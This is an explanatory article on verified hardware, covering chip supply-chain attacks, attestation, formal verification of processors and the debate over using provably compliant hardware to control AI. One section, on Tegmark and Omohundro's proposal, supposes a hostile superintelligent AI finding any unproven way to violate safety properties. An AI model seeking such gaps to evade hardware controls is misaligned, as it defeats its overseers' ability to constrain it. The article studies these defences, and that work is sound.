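# Verified hardware as a foundation for cybersecurity, biodefence and compute governance

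## What does it mean to verify hardware?

In computer security, verified hardware is hardware whose design, manufacture and running state someone other than the maker can check without relying on the maker's word alone. It matters most for high-assurance systems, whose failure would do so much harm that their owners need stronger evidence of security than a record of passed tests. Advocates propose using verified hardware to protect ordinary computers, defend against biological threats and support compute governance. Compute governance uses AI chips to check or enforce rules on AI, because few firms make these chips and inspectors can count them.

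People have worried about hidden changes to computers for decades. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) credited the idea behind his famous attack to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded work on the chips themselves, including the programmes TRUST (Trusted Integrated Circuits) and LADS (Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security) (Levine, 2020). Levine's *The Die is Cast* also describes a 2011 test in which the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors of military-grade chips to quote for part numbers that did not exist. The office received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from a handful of them.

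### A security key and its owner

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer and confirms its owner's identity at login. A chip inside it holds a secret number, the private key. At each login, the website sends a fresh random challenge, the chip signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the matching public key stored at registration. The private key never leaves the chip, so a thief who has only the owner's password cannot log in.

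All of this depends on facts about the chip that the owner cannot see. The chip must have no way of revealing the private key. It must be the chip the maker designed, not a copy with something added. The code on it must be the maker's, both at purchase and now.

A security key can leak its secrets even if its chip is genuine and runs the maker's own code. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes the security firm NCC Group's effort to reproduce one such leak in the widely sold YubiKey 5 Series. Thomas Roche and others at NinjaLab had discovered a subtle, long-standing side channel in the device's Infineon chip. A side channel is an unintended escape of secrets through timing, power use or radiation. An attacker who exploited this one could extract the private key and clone the device, without any tampering in the factory or the post.

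### From specification to running device

A chip starts as a specification, a precise statement of what the design must and must not do. For a security key, it might require that the chip sign only after the user touches a button, and that no sequence of commands read out the private key. Architects and customers agree on the specification. If they leave out electromagnetic leaks, a chip can meet every requirement and still leak information through its electromagnetic emissions.

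Design engineers then write the chip's source code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), which describes how data moves between the chip's registers, its small internal stores, at each tick of the clock. They rarely write all of it themselves, and license some ready-made circuit blocks, known as IP cores, from outside firms. Levine notes that the leading vendors' cores can end up in tens of billions of chips a year. A buyer of such a core usually has no trusted original to compare it with. Honest mistakes can enter at this stage, as can hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes that someone makes to a chip during design or manufacture.

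Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools place the gates, route the wires and produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which engineers store in the GDSII format. Specialist vendors supply these tools, and an attacker who tampered with one could add circuitry to the layout that no one could find by reading the RTL.

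Tapeout is the handover of the chip's layout to the factory, or foundry. The foundry or a contractor converts the layout into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer's pattern onto a silicon wafer. Many rounds of depositing, etching and implanting follow, and a complex chip can have more than 20 layers of metal wiring. An insider with the right access could edit or replace a mask. More subtly, an attacker could alter what a circuit does by changing the concentration of dopants, the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour.

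The finished wafer is tested and cut into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. An assembly firm seals each die in a package, which provides electrical connections and carries off heat, and another plant mounts the package on a circuit board. At these stages, counterfeiters can swap in a different chip, a dishonest tester can pass a bad one, and a board assembler can add an unauthorised component. In Bunnie Studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware designer Bunnie Huang adds that couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers could also tamper with hardware. An attacker may not need an insider, since he can buy a product, alter it and return it in its original box for the shop to resell.

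The last part to verify is firmware, the software that stays in a device when the power is off and starts it up again. Makers of modern PC boards release firmware source code only under strict nondisclosure agreements (Minnich, 2020, *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*). An attacker can change firmware during development, manufacturing or shipping. Unlike the silicon, firmware can also change after the sale, through updates.

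OpenTitan, an open-source security chip developed by Google and its partners, took nearly three years to go from a finished digital design to a product that customers could buy. The team declared the design complete in June 2023. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) set out a plan to make a small batch of engineering samples first, so that engineers could check the physical silicon before volume production. According to OpenTitan, production began at the chipmaker Nuvoton in February 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. Customers could not see most of what happened between the design's completion and the sale. Conventional chips go through a similar process with less of it made public, and a semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to a figure Levine cites.

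### Three questions

The places where things can go wrong fall into three groups, and each group needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Is the design right?
2. Did the factory make this chip to the design?
3. Is this device now running what it claims to run?

The design question is whether the RTL, and whatever the tools derive from it, matches the specification. The strongest available evidence is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification. Design errors are serious because they are present in every copy of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* describes such an error in two widely used processor cores, the XuanTie C910 and C920. A simple software update cannot fix it because the error is in the hardware.

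The manufacture question is whether a physical chip matches its design. The equivalent check is easy for software. A user can compute a downloaded program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file, compare it with the hash of the version that experts reviewed, and run the program a moment later. Nothing comparable exists for a chip, as Bunnie Studios explains. Looking at every transistor generally means stripping the chip down layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, so the buyer has to infer the condition of the rest of the batch from that one chip. Even if an inspection does no damage, someone can swap the chip between the check and its use.

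The running-state question is about a particular device at a particular moment. The usual evidence is attestation, a statement signed by the device that identifies its hardware and the software it is running. The Prover makes a claim about hardware, or about AI work done on it, and the Verifier checks the claim. Attestation normally relies on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity key, starts first and checks everything that starts after it. OpenTitan is one example. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that a user cannot rely on a piece of code's own report that it is trustworthy, so the checking has to begin somewhere certain and build up a chain from there. Cloud customers often want attestation for a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable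 to read or change.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The YubiKey owner could have had perfect evidence about manufacture and firmware and still have lost the private key to a flaw in the product itself. A flawless proof of a design does not help if someone edited the masks. Attestation is a signature that the chip itself produces, and a malicious chip can forge the result of a hash and report bad code as good. A Verifier who accepts an attestation has therefore already assumed that the chip's design and manufacture are sound.

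### Tested, certified, open, verified

Chip companies use the word "verification" more loosely than mathematicians do. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan, uses "design verification" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to mean simulating and testing a design to find bugs before manufacture. According to *Hardware Security*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, functional verification accounts for over half the cost of a new chip design. A manufacturer who advertises a verified chip may therefore mean only that its engineers simulated the chip at length.

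Testing runs a design, or a finished chip, on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Google reports that OpenTitan undergoes more than 40,000 tests a night, with coverage above 90% for both its source code and a planned list of behaviours. This is good evidence against ordinary bugs but weaker evidence against tampering by an adversary. If a Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) of them. Automatic test generators can catch changes to functions that the designers know about, but they cannot target added logic that they have no description of.

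A certificate is a judgement by an outside laboratory or authority that a product meets a standard. The buyer usually doesn't see the evidence behind it. The best-known standard for security chips is Common Criteria. In Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x*, Huang says that, as he understands the rules, evaluators count the effort an attacker would need to find a flaw, so publishing the source code can lower a chip's score. Large customers insist on certificates, and most security chips stay closed. Outsiders can also evaluate an open design. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, reports in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it attacked OpenTitan's engineering and production silicon in cooperation with the designers, who hardened the chip as a result. Such independent testing gives outsiders more evidence than the maker's own tests do,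 but it is not a proof.

Publishing a design lets people check it, but doesn't mean that anyone has. The Baochip-1x is a recent security chip that Huang built into spare space on a design by the company Crossbar. Its published RTL includes a circuit for the standard cipher AES that uses masking, a defence against side channels. A reader of the code commented that this style of masking has been known to be insecure since 2005. Huang replied that he had neither written nor reviewed that block and found the criticism plausible, and Crossbar later published a response about its design choices. The reader could raise the problem only because the code was open, but no one had settled it before then, even though the code was already open. A design can also be verified but closed, if a company proves it correct and shows the proof only to a few evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, so that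 everyone else depends on those evaluators.

"Open" can mean several things. RISC-V, for example, is an open instruction set, a public definition of the commands that a processor obeys. Minnich stresses that it defines how a processor must work and is not itself a processor. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor, but *RISCover* (2025) reports that most commercial builders keep their designs private. The paper presents a method for finding security flaws in these closed processors.

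A published design may also stop at the RTL. The essay *Can we trust everything without trusting anyone?* lists OpenTitan, Caliptra (a root of trust for data-centre chips) and the XiangShan processor as examples. Outsiders can read the logic of all three, but the layouts are closed, partly because a complete chip needs components that no open project owns. lowRISC lists the entropy source (which supplies random numbers), the memories and the power circuits among the parts that belong to silicon vendors and foundries. On the Baochip-1x, everything that computes on data is open, but the internal bus framework, the USB interface circuit and the analog parts are closed. Huang compares these parts to wires, whose output should match their input, but concedes that he cannot rule out a back door in the closed parts.

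An open layout goes further, because an inspector can compare it with a real die. Publishing one requires the foundry to release its process design kit, the rules and component libraries for its production line. The open kits that the essay cites reach down to 130 nanometres, roughly the level of closed chips 20 years ago, and are used mainly for teaching. (The Baochip-1x uses a 22-nanometre process.) Even with a full set of drawings, somebody has to compare them with the silicon to check that the chip was manufactured as designed. Bunnie Studios' *Supply Chain Security Talk* treats openness as necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an open design doesn't ensure that the hardware arrives untampered.

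### Who checks the checker?

Every check described so far uses tools that are themselves hardware and software, so the tools could be compromised too. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic demonstration of this in his Turing Award lecture. He targeted the compiler, which turns human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

Thompson first changed the C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and inserted a secret password while compiling it. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted the change. He therefore added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changagain. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the changes from the source. All the source code was now clean, but every new compiler built with the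 installed one would still carry the attack. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect users from code they did not wholly create themselves. He added that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels, and that one in microcode, the instructions inside the processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

The same problem arises in chip design, where the synthesis tool takes the place of the compiler. The computer that checks a proof, the electron microscope and the laptop on which a Verifier reads an attestation all contain chips too. The checks are still useful, but each result depends on the soundness of the tools behind it. There are ways to reduce the number of tools one has to trust. For example, if the same job is run through independently built tools, an attacker has to corrupt all of them in matching ways. A reader's note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture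 points to a PhD dissertation that works out a countermeasure to the compiler attack.

Bunnie Studios takes another approach, which is to make the device simple enough for a person to check almost unaided. Huang and his collaborators planned a messaging device, Betrusted, with a keyboard that its owner can remove and hold up to a light, and a black-and-white screen whose transistors are large enough to see through a cheap USB microscope. The processor could not be inspected this way, so they chose a programmable chip whose logic the owner can rearrange at random, which keeps an attacker in the factory from knowing which part to tamper with. The chip's silicon is closed, however, so the owner still has to trust its manufacturer.

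## Why is verified hardware said to be a foundation for secure systems?

Every security measure on a computer, from a password check to an encrypted message, runs on a chip, so a fault in the chip can defeat all of them at once. For this reason, advocates call verified hardware a foundation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for advanced AI, claims that almost any high-assurance application needs verified hardware, whether in cybersecurity, biodefence, critical infrastructure or compute governance. The claim is one item in a list, and the essay gives no argument for it. A full argument needs four premises.

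1. Guarantees about software assume that the hardware behaves as specified.
2. Hardware is hard to repair once it has left the factory.
3. A chip's supply chain has many closed parts, and a failure in any of them can undermine the finished device.
4. Parties who distrust each other need evidence that all of them can check.

If all four hold, people who depend on a high-assurance system need hardware that outsiders can verify.

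### Weighing the premises

Software depends on hardware for its security. seL4, a small operating-system core, comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification, but the proof assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. On a processor with an error like GhostWrite, an attacker could take over the machine even if the code and the proof had no mistakes.

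The difficulty of repairing chips mainly makes mistakes such as GhostWrite more serious. The maker can sometimes switch off the faulty feature through firmware, but a customer who needs that feature has to buy a new chip. This is a good reason to check for errors before manufacture, but it doesn't show that anyone except the maker needs to check.

Small risks add up along a long supply chain. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 firms work on a chip and each independently has a 1% chance of letting in a serious flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Real supply chains may be less fragile, because later checks catch some faults and many others don't affect security. But when a stage is closed to inspection, the buyer can't tell whether its faults were caught or are harmless.

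The argument depends most on the need for shared evidence. If a bank designed its own chip, made it in its own factory and used it only in its own vaults, it could rely on its own engineers' word, even though its software would still depend on the chip and a fault would still be expensive. The argument calls for hardware that outsiders can verify only when someone other than the maker has to rely on it. This limits the argument, because many computer users are content to trust a supplier.

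Shared evidence can make agreements possible between parties that don't trust each other. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions two facts such parties might want to confirm: that a DNA sequence on order has not been flagged as dangerous, and that a computing cluster has stayed below an agreed amount of calculation while training an AI model. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could confirm these facts while protecting trade secrets. According to the essay, outsiders would find test-based assurances much harder to trust unless the developer also shared sensitive data.

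### Buterin's case for openness

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader version of the argument in his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. The "full stack" is every layer of a system, from the chip to the application. Buterin wants each layer to be both open and verifiable, because publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it.

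His goal is common knowledge of security, meaning that everyone knows a system is secure, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a voting machine is perfectly secure but only the manufacturer and a few evaluators can confirm this, supporters of the losing candidate have no strong reason to accept the result, and the winner's supporters know this. If both sides could check the machine, and each knew that the other could, the losing side would no longer have this reason to dispute the result.

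Buterin applies the idea to devices ranging from biological sensors to the wallets that hold people's cryptocurrency keys. He limits it to uses that need high security but not speed. A wallet fits well because it signs only a few transactions a day, and a thief who extracts its key can take all the cryptocurrency it controls. His essay supports verified wallets more directly than verified AI chips, because owners of the largest AI chips pay for speed. Proposals such as flexHEG try to address this by placing a small, checkable processor beside a fast one.

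Buterin has also committed money to the idea. On 30 January 2026 he withdrew 16,384 ETH, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $45 million, and said he would spend it over several years on open-source, secure and verifiable software and hardware. He called the withdrawal his "own share of the austerity" while the Ethereum Foundation focused on its long-term finances and core protocol. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* later reported that he had sold 17,196 ETH since the start of February, for about $35 million. He sold about 5% more ETH than he had set aside, at an average price about a quarter lower than on the day of the withdrawal. The sales don't show which projects received the money.

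### Provably compliant hardware

Two years before Buterin's essay, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a much larger role for hardware. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, wanted a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. They proposed basing the controls on mathematical proofs, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

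They define provably compliant hardware as hardware that provably meets certain formal specifications. One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. Another is a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that only runs programs with an attached proof that they obey the rules.

In this scheme, people write a specification with help from AI. An AI system then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The chip checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. A 300-line Python program can check proofs in Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program, as long as that AI did not also write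 the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend these checks to physical actions. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their scheme, the AI chips would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesis machine would not make a sequence without a proof that it was safe, and the drones would not take off without their own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

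The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property of the computer can't be proved, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find.

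The theorem supports less than the subtitle claims. It implies that every safe design has a proof of safety, but that proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. A design can therefore be safe even if nobody has found its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but object that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence that an adversary could manipulate. Their objection is about what people can know, so it is a reason to want evidence that all parties can check. The theorem also applies only to a formal description of the computer, and a physical chip may not match its description.

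Tegmark and Omohundro list a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware among the open problems. Engineers can treat any physical system approximately as a computation, but they would have to bound the approximation error and work out what those bounds imply for the system's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. A device could erase its keys when it detects tampering, but an attacker might then trigger the erasure to disable the device.

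### Passwords and aircraft

One objection is that attackers rarely need to attack the chip. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that 31% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026), up from 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials, such as passwords, had fallen to 13%, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026). Together the two account for 44% of first entries, which is less than half. Passwork, a vendor writing about the same study, puts credential abuse at 39% of breaches when later steps are included, a figure that overlaps with the others. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

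For an ordinary company, these numbers are a good reason to install software updates and protect logins before worrying about hardware Trojans. They are weaker evidence about high-assurance systems, because breach counts leave out hardware back doors that nobody has noticed. The mix of attacks could also change as software improves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites the US military's HACMS programme as evidence that formal methods can remove exploitable bugs, and argues that verified software might let defenders escape the endless cycle of attack and repair. If that happened, determined attackers would have more reason to target the hardware.

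A different objection is that passengers fly safely in aircraft whose computers have proprietary designs, so high assurance doesn't always require openness. But an independent aviation regulator examines the manufacturer's evidence, so passengers don't rely on the manufacturer's word alone. The example therefore counts against Buterin's demand for openness more than against verification itself.

Aircraft designers also mostly guard against accidents, which investigators can study afterwards, while an attacker can design a hardware Trojan to stay inactive through every test. Airlines, passengers and manufacturers all want the plane to land safely, and they accept the regulator's authority. Two rival states checking each other's AI chips may have no regulator that both accept.

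### What a proof leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) disputes that proofs can guarantee what happens in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. This did not guarantee a successful landing, or rule out a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to computer programming and software, which means that perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

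*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) describes the same problem as a series of gaps between the properties people want, the specification that describes the system, the implementation, and the reality people care about. A mistake can enter between any two of these. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but thinks its advocates often claim too much for it.

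A formal specification can fail to capture what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system could meet this specification and still let him in. A similar gap in a hardware specification would allow flaws like EUCLEAK, the YubiKey leak.

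Both critics are especially doubtful about the DNA synthesis machine that makes only provably safe sequences. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

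Defenders answer that a much more modest guarantee can still be useful. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the proposals include machines that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and that proving this doesn't require simulating human bodies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can also monitor a system as it runs and switch control to a simpler backup if the measurements don't match the model.

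Agustin Martinez Suñe disputes a different part of Dickson's critique, the charge that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. He notes that their safety specification may itself include probabilities of harm. The correction is fair, but probabilities need care when there is an attacker. A Trojan triggered by a single 64-bit number would almost never activate on random inputs, but an attacker who knows the number can activate it every time. A security guarantee therefore has to hold for whatever input the attacker chooses. The essay's approach allows for this because its models can leave a quantity unspecified instead of assigning it a probability.

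These criticisms apply to some claims about chips more than others. The digital logic of a small processor follows rules that people wrote, so engineers can model it far more completely than a virus or a human body. Modelling becomes harder when the claim also covers radiation, ageing or physical tampering, and harder still when the specification includes a social goal, such as preventing the misuse of AI.

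### Necessary or sufficient?

None of these writers claims that verified hardware is enough to make a system secure. A fully verified server would still run a bank's faulty software exactly as written. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the programs as well as the chips, and laws that require manufacturers to use them.

The claim that verified hardware is necessary can mean several things. If it means that the hardware has to work correctly, it is nearly undeniable. If it means that someone other than the maker has to see good evidence, it is true of aviation too. The strongest version, that every party must be able to check the evidence, is plausible only if the parties have no authority they all trust. Even then, other arrangements could provide some of the assurance. For example, two governments could run the same calculation on computers each had built for itself and compare the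 answers. Buterin's limited claim is therefore easier to defend than the claim that virtually every high-assurance application needs verified hardware.

Dickson's criticism of safety proofs is one of the better arguments that verified hardware is necessary. If a company presents a valid proof that a certain machine is safe, a visitor still needs to know that the machine in the room is the one in the proof, with the same wires and transistors and no back door. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that cryptography could tie a proof to a particular system, perhaps using hardware such as flexHEG, but concedes that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with that hardware. The reply therefore works only if someone can verify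 the chip that does the signing.

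## How is a chip's design proved correct?

Engineers prove a chip's design correct by writing down what it must do and then using software to show that it does so on every possible input. Testing can't show this even for small circuits. An adder that sums two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years.

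A proof for a simple adder is short, because the circuit is a chain of 64 identical one-bit adders. Each takes one bit from each number (a and b) and a carry from its neighbour (c), and produces one bit of the sum (s) and a new carry (c′). The three input bits have only eight combinations, so an engineer can check by hand that a + b + c = s + 2c′. If the first k adders give the right answer for the lowest k bits, this equation guarantees that the next one makes the answer right for k + 1 bits. The first carry is 0, so by induction the sum is right for 64 bits or any other length. Commercial adders take more work to prove correct because their designers rearrange the carries for speed.

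### What the tools do

Equivalence checking compares two descriptions of the same circuit, usually the RTL and the netlist that the synthesis software made from it. The tool uses a logic solver to search for an input that would make their outputs differ. It either confirms that there is none or returns one. It can handle large designs if it can match the registers in one version with those in the other, because it then has to compare only the small pieces of logic between them. The check is harder if the design tools have moved the registers, or if a piece contains a large multiplier. It also can't find a mistake that both versions share.

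A model checker takes the RTL, a property and some assumptions about the inputs. The property is usually an assertion, a short rule that must hold at every clock tick. The tool may prove the property, stop without an answer, or find a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads from reset to a violation. Engineers can replay this sequence in a simulator to find the bug. Proofs are difficult because every extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with only 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10^30. Modern checkers avoid listing the states one by one, but they still fail on some designs. *CIll* (2026) reports 46 cases in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition that no participating checker solved. When engineers can't get a full proof, they often settle for a bounded one, which covers only a fixed number of ticks after reset.

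Interactive theorem proving requires mathematical definitions of the design and its specification, a theorem that relates them, and a proof that a person writes with the software's help. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used for this. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The number of states a design can be in doesn't matter much, because one theorem can cover a processor with any number of cores. The limit is usually the months or years of human work required.

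### A register that guards a key

A small example shows how a proof about a circuit with memory works. Suppose a security chip has three one-bit registers. "Unlocked" is 1 after the owner has entered the right PIN, "pending" is 1 when the chip has accepted a request for the key, and "release" is 1 when the key goes out. Three input signals, pin_ok, lock and request, can arrive at each tick. With a prime to mark a register's value after the tick, the chip follows these rules:

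- unlocked′ = (unlocked or pin_ok) and not lock
- pending′ = unlocked and request and not lock
- release′ = pending and not lock

The chip must never have release at 1 while unlocked is 0. At reset all three registers are 0, so the property holds at the start. The remaining step is to show that if the property holds at one tick, it also holds at the next.

The first attempt at induction fails because of the state where pending is 1 and both unlocked and release are 0. The property holds there, because release is 0. But if no signal arrives, release becomes 1 at the next tick while the device is still locked, which violates the property. Engineers call this a counterexample to induction. It isn't necessarily a bug, because the chip may be unable to reach that state.

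In this design, no state leads to the troublesome one, in which pending is 1 but the device is locked. Pending becomes 1 only if the device was unlocked and no lock signal arrived, and in that case the device stays unlocked. The rule "if pending is 1, unlocked is 1" therefore holds at reset and after every tick. Such a rule is called an invariant, and it completes the proof. Release becomes 1 only if pending was 1 and no lock signal arrived. By the invariant, the device was unlocked, and without a lock signal it stays unlocked. A model checker could also prove the property without the invariant by assuming that the property held for several ticks in a row, a method called k-induction. Two ticks are enough here because the troublesome state has no predecessor.

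If the designer had left "and not lock" out of the rule for pending, the invariant would be false and the chip would have a bug. If the owner locked the device at the same tick as a request arrived, pending would be 1 on a locked device, and the chip would send out the key at the next tick. A tester would catch this only by sending both signals at once.

Even the correct proof doesn't show that the chip checks the PIN, because the property doesn't mention it. A chip whose pin_ok signal was stuck at 1 would satisfy the property and release the key to anyone. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that tools can prove assertions that are weak or vacuous. A vacuous assertion might state what happens after an event that can never occur. Engineers can look for such assertions with mutation testing, in which they plant errors in a correct design and see whether the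 assertions fail.

### Proofs about an instruction set

A processor's natural specification is its instruction set, and a security flaw in the instruction set would appear in every chip that followed it correctly. Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International looked for such flaws in Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. CHERI replaces ordinary memory pointers with capabilities, which limit what memory a program can use and how.

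A machine-checked proof published in 2022 shows that software on Morello cannot give itself capabilities beyond those it can already reach. The guarantee holds until control passes to another part of the system through a permitted route. The proof covers any code, including code written by an attacker.

Arm's 62,000-line definition of the instruction set grew to 210,000 lines when the team translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle. According to the team's account on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, this was close to the most that such software could handle. The team therefore took each instruction separately and proved that every capability it writes to a register follows from its inputs by permitted steps, and that a suitable capability authorises every memory access it makes. If each instruction preserves the security property, so does any sequence of them, by the same kind of induction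 as for the key register.

The proof was about 54,500 lines long, of which software generated 37,000. Checking it took 7 hours and 20 minutes of processor time on a laptop. Two people spent about 24 person-months on the main proof, after some 23 person-months of preparation. They found three errors in the specification that would have broken the security property, and Arm fixed them before sending the design to be manufactured.

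The team assumed that the mapping between virtual and physical memory stays fixed and that no external debugger is active. They considered one sequence of instructions at a time and did not verify the translation from Arm's language into Isabelle. The largest omission is the hardware, because the proof covers only the instruction set. The team said that proving Morello's circuits implement it was beyond the state of the art. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) later proved a stronger property, that software components on Morello can keep their contents strongly sealed off from each other, but this result also covers the architecture and not the circuits.

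### From instruction set to circuit

Researchers have closed this gap for a much smaller processor, CHERIoT-Ibex. It is Microsoft's CHERI version of Ibex, the RISC-V core that OpenTitan uses. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares the processor's RTL with Microsoft's official specification. The specification is written in Sail, a language for defining instruction sets, so the team built a tool to translate it into a form that a commercial model checker could read. An earlier team had translated a specification by hand, which took so long that they could only cover instructions that succeed.

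Ploix and colleagues set out to prove that if the processor and the specification start in the same state, they produce the same endless sequence of memory reads and writes. They also proved that the processor doesn't get stuck. Most of the proofs used k-induction. The researchers found nearly all the invariants by hand, by studying counterexamples to failed inductions, as in the key register example.

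The work found around 30 bugs, four of which would have let a program widen its own access to memory. In one, the processor checked an address by subtracting the size of the access from the top of the permitted region. If the top was 0 and the size was 4, the result wrapped round to 2^32 − 4, so a program could reach memory outside its region. Another bug occurred only when a program jumped to a forbidden address, memory was slow to reply and an interrupt arrived before the reply. The design was still immature, and ordinary simulation would have found some of the bugs, but the researchers doubt that it would have found many of the ones that depend on several instructions interacting.

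They also checked the ordinary Ibex, which its developers had already tested extensively. They found that after one unusual kind of change to the memory-protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old settings. They did not consider this a significant vulnerability, but it shows that proofs can find mistakes in mature designs too.

The result still has gaps. Ploix and colleagues have not yet proved that the processor and the specification match the first time they are compared, which they assumed as the starting point of their induction. They did not obtain conclusive proofs for multiplication and division. They also assumed that memory replies within a fixed time, and left out debug mode and memory bus errors, partly because the specification doesn't describe them.

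A system can fail even if each layer is correct, because the layers may rest on different assumptions about one another. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem for a lightbulb that responds to commands over a network. It described the application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor together in Coq, and proved in a single theorem that the whole system behaves correctly. The proof would have failed at any interface where the assumptions of two layers conflicted.

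MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem's scope as "everything digital". The theorem doesn't cover the tools that turn the processor's description into a working circuit, or the physical device. It also doesn't rule out leaks through timing, because it is about correct behaviour.

### Whole devices that keep secrets

A hardware security module is a device that holds secret keys and performs a few operations with them; a security key is a simple example. The device must return correct results and reveal nothing else, even to an attacker who controls the computer it is plugged into.

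*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) turns this requirement into a definition that compares two worlds. In the real world, an attacker can set every input wire of the device and read every output wire at every clock tick. In the ideal world, the attacker interacts with an emulator, a program that imitates the device's wires but can make only the queries that the specification allows. If the attacker can't tell the two worlds apart, the real device reveals no more than the specification does, because the emulator has nothing more to reveal. The definition resembles that of zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.

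The Knox framework checks the circuit and its software together. It found a bug in a device that releases a secret to anyone who enters the right PIN but allows only ten wrong guesses. The device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the counter after a right one. A thief could cut the power between those two moments on each attempt, so that wrong guesses never counted and he could try every PIN. The software gave the right answers and survived ordinary power failures, so a proof of correctness alone would not have revealed the problem.

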